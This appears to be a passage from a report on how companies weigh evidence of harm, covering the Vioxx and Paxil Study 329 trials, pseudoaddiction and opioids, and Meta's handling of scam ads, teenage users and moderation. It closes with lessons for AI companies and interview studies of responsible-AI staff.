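In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, announced that the paper had left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. Including them brought the count to 20 in the Vioxx group against 4 in the comparison group, a fivefold difference (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*). The missing cases also weakened a reassurance in the paper. Bombardier and colleagues had reported that 38% of the heart attacks happened to the 4% of patients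 who should have been taking aspirin for an existing heart condition, and that the difference between the groups was not significant among the other patients. All three missing cases were among these other patients, which raised their count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. That difference still fell just short of statistical significance, but the editors called the contrast between the two sets of patients misleading.

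The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made updated data public. They had assumed the cases came too late for the authors to include. Then lawyers suing Merck obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000 showing that at least two of the authors knew about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication. A computer diskette also showed that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

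Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Such dates stop a company from ending its count at a flattering moment. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's academic authors, told Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that investigators outside Merck didn't learn of the additional events until six months after publication. He added that "one could argue we didn't have to know", because the events were not part of the predefined study. But according to the editors' two tables, the cut-off excluded about 383 patient-years of treatment in each group, with three heart attacks on Vioxx and none on naproxen. The authors could have kept to the cut-off and mentioned the later cases in a sentence.

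A trial with a placebo group finally distinguished between the two explanations. Merck wanted to know whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, so in a trial called APPROVe, researchers gave 1,287 people 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 people a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues report that 46 people on Vioxx had a confirmed clot-related event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 26 on the placebo. There were 21 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 9 in the placebo group. Ten people died in each group. Naproxen couldn't explain the difference, because neither group was taking it. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that the trial stopped on 30 September 2004, about two months early, on the advice of its outside safety board, and that Merck withdrew Vioxx from the market the same day.

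Merck therefore had an evidence threshold for heart attacks and withdrew Vioxx at once when a trial met it, but the threshold was high. Merck sold the drug for almost four years after the VIGOR paper, and the trial that settled the question, APPROVe, was designed to study polyps. Merck's defenders can point out that it had planned to assess cardiovascular safety in APPROVe, and that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. But a meta-analysis summarised in *Tips from Other Journals* found that the risk didn't depend on the length of the trial. It counted 52 heart attacks on Vioxx and 12 in the comparison groups, and found no significant protection from naproxen.

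We can't tell from these papers whether anyone at Merck doubted the naproxen explanation while defending it. Motivated reasoning may have made it more persuasive inside the company, but the explanation also had a real basis in pharmacology.

### Study 329 and "emotional lability"

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil in the United States) on depressed teenagers. In the trial, called Study 329, doctors at 12 centres gave 275 patients aged 12 to 18 a placebo, paroxetine or the older antidepressant imipramine for eight weeks. The psychiatrist Martin Keller and his colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

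Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, analysed the trial again using its original protocol. Scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, when the protocol treated a difference of 4 points as the smallest that would matter to patients. They also counted more patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour:

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
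|---|---|---|---|
| Paper of 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's full trial report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis of 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The counts differ partly because of how companies record side effects. A doctor in a trial describes what happened in ordinary words. A coder then translates this into a standard term from a dictionary, and the published tables count only the standard terms. In SmithKline Beecham's dictionary, most suicidal thoughts and acts came under "emotional lability", which usually means laughing or crying unexpectedly, so a psychiatrist reading the tables would have had no reason to think of suicide.

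The reanalysts used MedDRA, a dictionary that has terms for suicidal ideation and self-harm and that regulators and GSK itself now use. They also counted events that happened while patients were coming off the drug. The company seems to have assigned those events to a later phase of the trial, so part of the dispute, as with VIGOR, was about which weeks to count.

Other choices also made the drug look milder. Keller and colleagues grouped psychiatric side effects under "nervous system" with headaches and dizziness, which are common whatever people take. On that count, paroxetine had less than twice as many events as the placebo, 115 against 65. Without the headaches and dizziness, it had about four times as many, 61 against 15. The 2001 paper also listed only side effects that occurred in at least 5% of patients. If coders enter one agitated patient under "anxiety", another under "nervousness"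 and a third under "emotional lability", a side effect that affects one patient in ten can fall below 5% under every heading.

Keller and colleagues, and later GSK, discounted the harms because the differences from the placebo were not statistically significant, but the coding affects that argument too. If paroxetine made no difference, a gap at least as lopsided as 5 against 1 would occur about 21% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. A gap at least as lopsided as 11 against 2 would occur about 2% of the time, below the usual cut-off of 5%. Le Noury and colleagues ran no such tests because they thought a trial designed to measure benefit could not give a meaningful test of harm.

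GSK told the reanalysts in 2013 that the 2001 paper "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and was not false, fraudulent or misleading. Some evidence supports an innocent explanation of the coding. The protocol didn't name a coding dictionary, and SmithKline Beecham used its existing one, which derived from an FDA system. Staff could therefore have used "emotional lability" because it was the label they had, as with "customer convenience" at GM, without anyone choosing it to protect paroxetine.

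One of the reanalysts has described an internal company document, made public in 2004, that acknowledged the trial had failed to show a benefit in minors. According to him, the document proposed publishing the good parts for commercial reasons. That helps explain why the paper called the drug effective, but not how coders labelled suicidal events. David Henry, a University of Toronto professor who wrote an editorial about the reanalysis, told HealthDay's *Antidepressant Paxil Isn't Safe for Teens, New Analysis Says* that the original report "was misleading", but he left open whether anyone had meant it to be.

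One of the reanalysts had testified against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents for a case about this trial. To guard against bias, the team coded events without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and they posted their data for others to check. They read only 93 of the 275 patients' forms, mostly those of patients who had dropped out, and said that other reasonable decisions about a few cases would change their totals. Their figure of 11 is therefore uncertain, but the company's own report already listed 7, compared with 5 in the 2001 paper.

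The Paxil Study 329 paper is still in the literature. By October 2025, other publications had cited it 451 times (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). The journal added a warning on 30 September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction (Gizmodo, *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased teen suicides*). A judge dismissed the suit in 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

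### Pseudoaddiction

In the Merck and GSK cases, somebody had already counted the adverse events, but the argument over opioid painkillers was about whether a patient's behaviour was a side effect at all.

In 1989 two doctors, David Weissman and David Haddox, described a 17-year-old with leukaemia, pneumonia and severe chest pain. The hospital gave him 5 mg of morphine every four to six hours. After a few days he was asking for doses early, requesting particular drugs by name, and moaning and crying when staff were near. Weissman and Haddox argued that he seemed addicted only because his doses were too small to control his pain. They called this **pseudoaddiction**, and the treatment was to believe the patient and give enough of the drug.

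They may well have been right about him. Doctors did leave many people in pain, and opioids work well for severe short-term pain. But other doctors extended the idea to patients with long-term pain, for whom addiction was a much greater danger. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found 224 papers in the medical literature that used the term. Of these, 206 took the condition for granted. The other 18 argued for it, questioned it or added to it, and none of the 224 tested whether it existed.

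Pseudoaddiction would have been hard to test for. Under one 2003 proposal, doctors would use the same 12 criteria for addiction and pseudoaddiction, and distinguish them by asking whether the patient was trying to relieve pain. Another suggestion was to raise the dose and see whether the troubling behaviour stopped. But someone who is addicted also stops asking for a drug, at least for a while, after getting more of it, so the test was likely to favour a higher dose whichever condition the patient had.

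This kind of reclassification is unusually convenient for a seller because it turns a warning sign, which would normally lead doctors to prescribe less of a drug, into a reason to prescribe more. US deaths from opioid overdoses rose from 4,030 in 1999 to 16,651 in 2010, but Greene and Chambers don't claim to know how many, if any, resulted from the idea of pseudoaddiction. Prescribing rose for other reasons too, including a campaign to get doctors to take pain more seriously and insurers that paid for pills more readily than for addiction treatment.

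Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, did not invent the idea, but it supported people who later wrote about it. The 1989 paper disclosed no company funding. Of the 224 papers, 22 disclosed money from drug companies, and 9 of those named Purdue. Of the 18 papers that discussed the idea in any depth, six were sceptical. Four of the 18 had company funding, and all four were in favour. That pattern is suggestive but weak, because it would occur about 16% of the time if funding were spread at random among the 18. It may also arise if a company pays people who already agree with it.

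*The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence*, which draws on the industry's internal documents, describes other ways companies spread convenient research. They put scientific articles into presentations for their sales staff and paid for courses for doctors that cited them. Non-profit and government bodies then repeated the claims. A doctor might get the same idea from a professor, a guideline and a sales representative without realising that all three relied on the same few articles.

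Some supporters later changed their minds. The psychologist Steven Passik and his colleagues wrote in a 2011 paper, quoted by Greene and Chambers, that use of the term had "expanded beyond the scope initially intended". They had also come to think that higher doses were often not the best way to reduce pain.

### Company funding across thousands of trials

Well-known failures such as Vioxx and Study 329 can't show how often company money affects results. A better guide is the review that Andreas Lundh and colleagues published in 2017 for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers doing this kind of work take the published trials of some type of drug or device, sort them by who paid, and compare how often each group favours the product. The Cochrane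 reviewers combined 75 of these comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials.

Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of independent trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of industry-funded trials did.

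There is good evidence that industry-funded studies report more favorable results on benefits, but much weaker evidence that they do so on harms. An earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, found that industry-funded studies were less likely to report harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. In the 2017 update, the reviewers could pool only four papers on harms, and the result was too imprecise to show whether this was true.

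A difference between the two groups of trials also doesn't prove that companies distort anything. A company may pay for large trials mainly when earlier results suggest that its drug works, which would make its trials succeed more often. It can also compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, or leave disappointing results unpublished. The Cochrane reviewers found that the usual measures of trial quality did not explain the gap, and industry trials were, if anything, better at concealing from patients and doctors who was taking which drug. If there is a bias, it probably enters more through the choice of questions, comparisons and wording than through sloppy experiments. VIGOR, for example, was a large and careful trial with an awkward choice of comparison drug.

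More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry, and in 85 of 106 trials (80%) funded jointly by industry and others. Both percentages are probably higher than in medicine as a whole, because doctors tend to cite trials of treatments that work.

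Companies also control most of the data. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data independently of the sponsor and its contractors in only one of these trials.

### What carries over to AI

Like drug companies, AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own products and decide how to label it. If a user writes about wanting to die and a chatbot answers badly, a reviewer at the company might log the conversation as "self-harm", "emotional topic" or "unhelpful answer". Perhaps only the first label would send it to the safety team. If the company published a table of safety incidents, conversations with the other two labels would be missing, much as suicidal teenagers were missing from a table that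 listed "emotional lability".

The choice of comparison also matters for AI. If a company's model gives dangerous medical advice four times as often as a rival's, the company could say that the rival's model is unusually cautious. That might be true, but it would be hard to tell without a third group, such as people who looked up the same questions in a medical reference.

Medicine has better ways to settle such arguments than the AI industry does. Doctors broadly agree on what a heart attack is, and in APPROVe an outside committee confirmed each one without knowing which pills the patient had taken. There is no similarly accepted definition of being too dependent on a chatbot. APPROVe also had a placebo group, whereas people who use chatbots choose to do so and may differ in many ways from people who don't. AI companies can run randomised experiments on their users, but a two-week experiment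 that measures satisfaction would not detect a harm that takes 18 months to appear.

Drug companies also have to give a regulator their trial data to get a licence. This requirement allowed the FDA to publish the three heart attacks missing from the journal's VIGOR paper four years before the journal's editors objected to the omission. AI companies have no comparable duty to run controlled trials and hand over the results before they sell a model. But outsiders can test a released model in a way they can't test a drug, by asking it the same dangerous question a thousand times and counting the bad answers. They still can't see what happened to the people who followed the advice.

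## How have social media companies decided which harms to act on?

A social media company doesn't need a licence to launch a feature, and no regulator collects its test results as the FDA does for medicines. Most of what outsiders know about how these companies rank harms comes from leaks and lawsuits. The fullest records concern Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns almost all its money from advertising. These records mainly cover fraud by advertisers and the apps' effects on teenagers.

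### Scam advertisements at Meta

In November 2025 Reuters began publishing a series, which won a Pulitzer Prize, based on four years of Meta's internal documents. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. Its staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. Those ads earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

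In 2022 Meta classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem because it saw them as a bad "user experience", a label similar to GM's "customer convenience". Managers told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these could upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce revenue. Scams that used unknown companies to take ordinary people's savings were a lower priority.

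Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company bans an advertiser only when the estimate reaches 95%. Under the threshold formula, W/(W + L), Meta therefore acts as if banning an honest advertiser (W) were 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in business (L). Suppose 100 advertisers are each rated 90% likely to be committing fraud, and the ratings are accurate. Banning them all would stop 90 fraudsters and hurt 10 honest businesses. If each wrongful ban counts 19 times, the bans do 190 units of harm and prevent 90, so all 100 keep advertising.

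Platforms have decent reasons to weigh wrongful bans heavily. A wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that finds most of its customers on Instagram, and an automated system that screens millions of advertisers will make many such mistakes. But one fraudster can rob hundreds of people, so a ratio of 19 to 1 is hard to defend if the victims' losses count in full.

The calculation also assumes that Meta either bans an advertiser or does nothing. Since 2024, Meta has had a third option, which it calls a "penalty bid". Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram bid against one another for space, and Meta makes likely scammers who fall below the 95% threshold pay more to win. If this shrinks a scammer's audience, a missed scammer does less damage and L is smaller, so the 95% threshold implies less indifference to victims than it first seems to.

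Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, objects that the penalty also rewards Meta for keeping suspicious advertisers, since "a scammer's penalty is Meta's profit". Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. If so, Meta lost a little money on the scheme, though perhaps much less than it would have lost by banning the same advertisers.

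### The revenue guardrail and the biggest accounts

Meta also limited how much revenue it would lose by acting against suspicious advertisers. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted them could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails", and noted that honest ads blocked by mistake would also count towards the limit.

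Uren observes that a company willing to forgo $135 million over a $16 billion problem still has a $16 billion problem. The comparison is a little unfair because the first figure covers half a year and the second a whole year. Meta can also sell a blocked ad's space to another advertiser, so it might be able to block scam ads worth much more than $135 million while losing only that much revenue. But even ten times as much would be $1.35 billion, and ads for scams and banned goods would have brought in about $9 billion in that half-year at the 2024 rate.

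Meta also seems to have given advertisers more chances when losing them would cost it more. It would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Large advertisers run more ads, so they would collect more strikes even if they broke the rules at the same rate as small ones, but Meta could have adjusted for that by counting strikes per thousand ads. Four fraudulent campaigns that it removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

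In November 2024 Meta's staff compared this income with the likely penalties. The company expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. It earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, and the staff wrote that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". They also recorded that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. In the formula, L was the fine, and users' losses to scammers counted only to the extent that a regulator might make Meta pay for them.

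Meta once rated scams "low severity", but by 2025 it gave its handling of them the highest possible score in an internal ranking of risks. The ranking covered legal, regulatory, financial and reputational risks to Meta itself, and the company's response in Japan fit this focus. Regulators there were judging Meta by searching its public ad library, so staff found out which words people used to look for scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what came up. Meta spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that this removed real scams. Staff described the aim as making bad ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and they later used the method in other countries.

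### The team that worked on Chinese advertisers

China blocks Meta's apps, but Chinese companies can still use them to advertise to people abroad. These companies spent $18.4 billion on ads in 2024, more than a tenth of Meta's revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

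The team was then asked to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document from late 2024. Reuters could not find out what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said. Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. In February 2025 managers dropped the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere, and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm". By the middle of 2025 banned ads again made up about 16% of Meta's revenue from China.

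Stone disputed this account. He said in a post on Threads, Meta's social network, that Zuckerberg had told teams to redouble their efforts against fraud everywhere instead of in particular markets (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*). He told Reuters that the special team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. But Meta's staff believed that China was the source of about a quarter of all ads for scams and banned products on its platforms, and the team working on it had just halved the problem. This weakens the case for spreading effort across the world, which can be sensible if the worst frauds come from elsewhere.

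Staff at Meta found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly through accounts that Meta specially protected. In May 2025, one employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese partners that controlled them. A colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The safety staff proposed closing a few of the worst accounts, worth $2.8 million a month, and first checked that colleagues responsible for advertising growth wouldn't object. Meta later said that those figures weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

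### Meta's reply

Stone said that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found that the true share was lower, but he would not give the new figure. According to Stone, Meta made the estimate to justify spending on fighting fraud, and then spent the money. He said that the 0.15% limit came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that it was not Meta's policy to act only when forced. He also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that by November Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. He said Meta fights fraud and scams "aggressively" because users, honest advertisers and Meta itself don't want them.

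Some of the documents support him. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Managers also congratulated staff who reduced scams.

The 58% is harder to interpret because reports fall when there are fewer scams, but also when people give up reporting. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but people who get no answer when they report a message may not bother to report an ad. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that no platform publishes how common scams are on it, so outsiders can't check whether the true number fell.

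Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Uren says that in some of these cases, criminals may only have used WhatsApp to talk to people they had found elsewhere, and that it would be odd to blame a private messaging service for that.

### Identity checks at Google and in Taiwan

Google sells more advertising than Meta, and it chose a costlier way to deal with scammers. In 2020 it announced it would gradually check the identity of every advertiser, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta estimated that doing the same would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, and it decided to wait until laws required verification. Meta spokesman Andy Stone says that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that advertisers Meta considers verified now bring in 70% of its revenue. Meta's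 staff concluded in April 2025 that it was "easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google".

Both companies depend on advertising, so commercial pressure alone can't explain why they differ. Google may have had less to lose from checks, or its managers may have cared more. Competition could even have pushed Meta towards a stricter rule, since Meta's staff noted in 2024 that Google's policy was changing what regulators and the industry expected. But Google has scam ads too. Platformer reports that it removed 415 million of them in 2024, which could be because it catches more scams or because it attracts more.

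In 2024 Taiwan ordered large platforms to verify all advertisers and said it would fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to comply. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in ads for investment scams, though it had also built a system to scan ads and a website for reporting them.

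Meta's systems then showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries, which recovered much of the revenue. A staff member wrote, "This would go for harm as well." The fine had raised L only in Taiwan.

### What Meta knew about teenagers

Nobody doubts that scams harm the people who lose money to them. It is harder to tell whether Instagram makes teenagers unhappy, and Meta has had more room to dispute the evidence.

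In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta). *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the later lawsuits to those articles, which showed that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. Facebook's researchers had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

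Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. On 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The company also pointed out that such surveys can't establish cause. These were fair objections, since teenagers may misjudge what makes them unhappy. But a company can run an experiment when a survey is inconclusive, and Facebook had tried one.

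According to a court filing that Reuters reported in November 2025, Facebook worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Facebook cancelled further work and attributed the result to negative media coverage of the company, which might have led participants to expect to feel better. Meta spokesman Andy Stone says the company stopped because the method was flawed. The criticism has some force, because participants knew they had given up Facebook. But the company could have designed a better study, and outside economists had already found a small improvement in well-being when they paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Project Mercury also covered Facebook users in general, so it can't establish how Instagram affects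 14-year-old girls.

Facebook also restricted who could see such work. In October 2021, soon after Haugen's disclosures, The New York Times reported that Facebook had closed some internal discussion groups about safety to most employees. This made another leak less likely, but it also made it harder for engineers to learn about problems that other teams had found.

Haugen's documents also covered a 2018 change to Facebook's News Feed, which began to favour posts that would prompt "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. According to the Wall Street Journal, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. Anger produces a lot of comments, and Facebook's staff soon warned that publishers and political parties were posting more divisive material because it did well. They proposed giving less weight to posts likely to spread through long chains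 of sharing. Facebook did this for political and health content in 2020, but a manager wrote that Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it if it would materially reduce interactions. The number of interactions thus limited safety work much as a revenue guardrail would.

Facebook presented the 2018 change as good for users' well-being, and increasing use of the app was not its only aim. It had just reduced the number of viral videos in the feed, which Zuckerberg said cut use by about 50 million hours a day. The Journal found that Facebook also introduced the new scoring because people had been commenting and posting less, a reason it had publicized less.

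In 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's rules for its chatbots, which allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. After Reuters asked about the passages, Meta removed them and said they had been a mistake. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had earlier scolded managers for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the bots boring. Meta had no comment on that. If their account is right, he considered the restrictions overcautious, but that doesn't mean he knew what the rules allowed with children.

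### The verdicts and the settlement of 2026

Juries began to decide cases about teenagers in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that harmed a young woman known as KGM, and awarded her about $6 million. Fortune (2026) noted that another 1,200 school districts had filed cases. Meta said it would appeal in New Mexico, and both companies appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July after a judge refused to overturn it, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

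The largest case began in Oakland in August. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of designing features that addicted children and of hiding the danger. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit before safety and that it earns nothing from people who stop using the app. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record. On 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict, Meta settled with 47 states for about $17 billion.

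Ortutay and Chan compare the settlement with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The states will receive the money over ten years, so the full sum comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of that revenue. About $5 billion of the total depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar limits and making payments of their own. Part of the payment is for the sharing of Facebook users' data with the political consultants Cambridge Analytica, rather than for harm to teenagers (Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2026).

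The changes to the apps may cost Meta more than the payment. Meta (2026) says that users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which they can lift only with a parent's permission, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Direct messages are exempt. If YouTube and TikTok join, the limit will fall to one hour for each app. Meta argues that teenagers would otherwise move to a rival. That is probably true of some of them, but the argument also serves Meta's commercial interest in keeping them.

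New Mexico won a much larger sum in a different case in October, when a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for deceiving people about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion, saying the state had not proved that the statements harmed anyone, and a higher court may well reduce the award. The case did not concern scam ads, but it suggests that a company's forecast of its fines can be far too low.

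### When a platform removes too much

Platforms also make the opposite mistake of removing posts they should allow. In 2020 Instagram's automated system took down a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed nudity to raise awareness of the disease. In February 2021 Facebook banned the claim that people had made the virus that causes Covid-19, then lifted the ban in May as scientists and the US government took the idea of a laboratory accident more seriously.

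On 7 January 2025 Meta said that its moderation had been too strict and announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. It also dropped some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, and said its systems would need more confidence before removing a post. For less serious violations, it would mostly wait for a user to complain. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but would take down fewer innocent people's posts.

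If Kaplan's estimate was right, Meta had been removing ordinary users' posts when it was, on average, 80% to 90% sure of a violation, but it required 95% certainty before banning an advertiser. Some of this gap is justified because losing an account is worse than losing a post, but advertisers are also Meta's paying customers.

Meta's figures for the next few months fit the trade-off that Zuckerberg described. The company reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. People whose posts Meta had removed for no good reason may find that trade-off worthwhile. But these figures are averages, and a small rise across billions of views may fall mostly on a few groups of people.

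Commercial pressure is only one possible reason for the change. Donald Trump, who had long accused Facebook of censoring conservatives, was about to return to the presidency, and Zuckerberg called the election a "cultural tipping point". In August 2024 he had already written to Congress that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19 and that he regretted not objecting more openly. Less moderation is also cheaper. The announcement doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered, and Zuckerberg may simply have believed that the old rules were wrong.

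Kaplan publicly placed fraud and scams among the "high-severity" violations that Meta's automated systems would keep scanning for, along with terrorism and child sexual exploitation. A month later, the manager of the team that vetted advertisers reminded colleagues about the revenue guardrail.

### Automated reviews of new features

Meta has also changed who judges the risks of a new feature. For years, human reviewers checked almost every important update for dangers to privacy, children and public debate before release. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with conditions to meet before launch.

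Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated problems. Automated review could well be better than human review for small changes, because it is quick and applies the same rules to everyone, while tired reviewers miss things. But NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including risks to young people and the safety of its AI.

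The system has to rely on what the product team writes. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Even an honest team can describe only the dangers it has thought of. A GM engineer filling in such a form about the Cobalt in 2004 would have reported that the engine could stall, but would have had no reason to mention the airbags.

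## What happens to staff who raise risks inside AI companies?

Many technology companies employ people, with titles such as "responsible AI lead" or "safety researcher", to notice dangers that a product team has missed. Most of them can advise against a launch but can't stop one. Their warnings have an effect only if they persuade someone with more power, and trying to do so can damage their careers.

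### Interviews with ethics and responsible AI staff

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed "ethics owners", their term for the Silicon Valley staff responsible for handling ethical problems across a company's products. Metcalf and colleagues found that the companies' commitment to ethics risked being absorbed by older commitments to meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism. Roughly, these are the beliefs that clever engineers can work out for themselves what is right, that every harm has a technical fix, and that a firm can act ethically only as far as the market rewards it. The last belief puts ethics owners in much the same position as the GM engineers who needed a business case for a better switch.

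For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations that built or used AI. Many described companies that acted on a problem only after outside pressure, such as bad press. People often did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. The workers had little formal authority and relied on relationships for influence, but frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships. Ali and colleagues concluded that people who raised ethical problems often took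 a high personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

Staff who raise risks learn to describe them in terms that managers already act on. Suppose an employee thinks a hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants. She might call this a quality problem because the tool misses good candidates, a legal problem because someone could sue, or a reputational problem because a newspaper could find out. Any of these descriptions may get the tool fixed. But she has reclassified the risk, and her argument now depends on the new category. If she calls it a legal problem and the lawyers decide a lawsuit is unlikely, she loses the argument, even though the tool still rejects older applicants unfairly.

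The formula for a firm's evidence threshold, W/(W + L), also works for a single employee. Suppose she would lose nine units of goodwill with her colleagues if she raised a false alarm, and one if she stayed silent about a real danger, because nobody would know she had suspected it. She'll speak up only if she is more than 90% sure the danger is real. Her managers may never hear about a danger she thinks is 60% likely, and they can truthfully say that no one raised it.

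More recent research suggests that conditions have improved in some ways. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, the work had become more routine, and more companies used toolkits and guidelines, but practitioners still often lacked training and support from their organisations. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but have an interest in its reputation.

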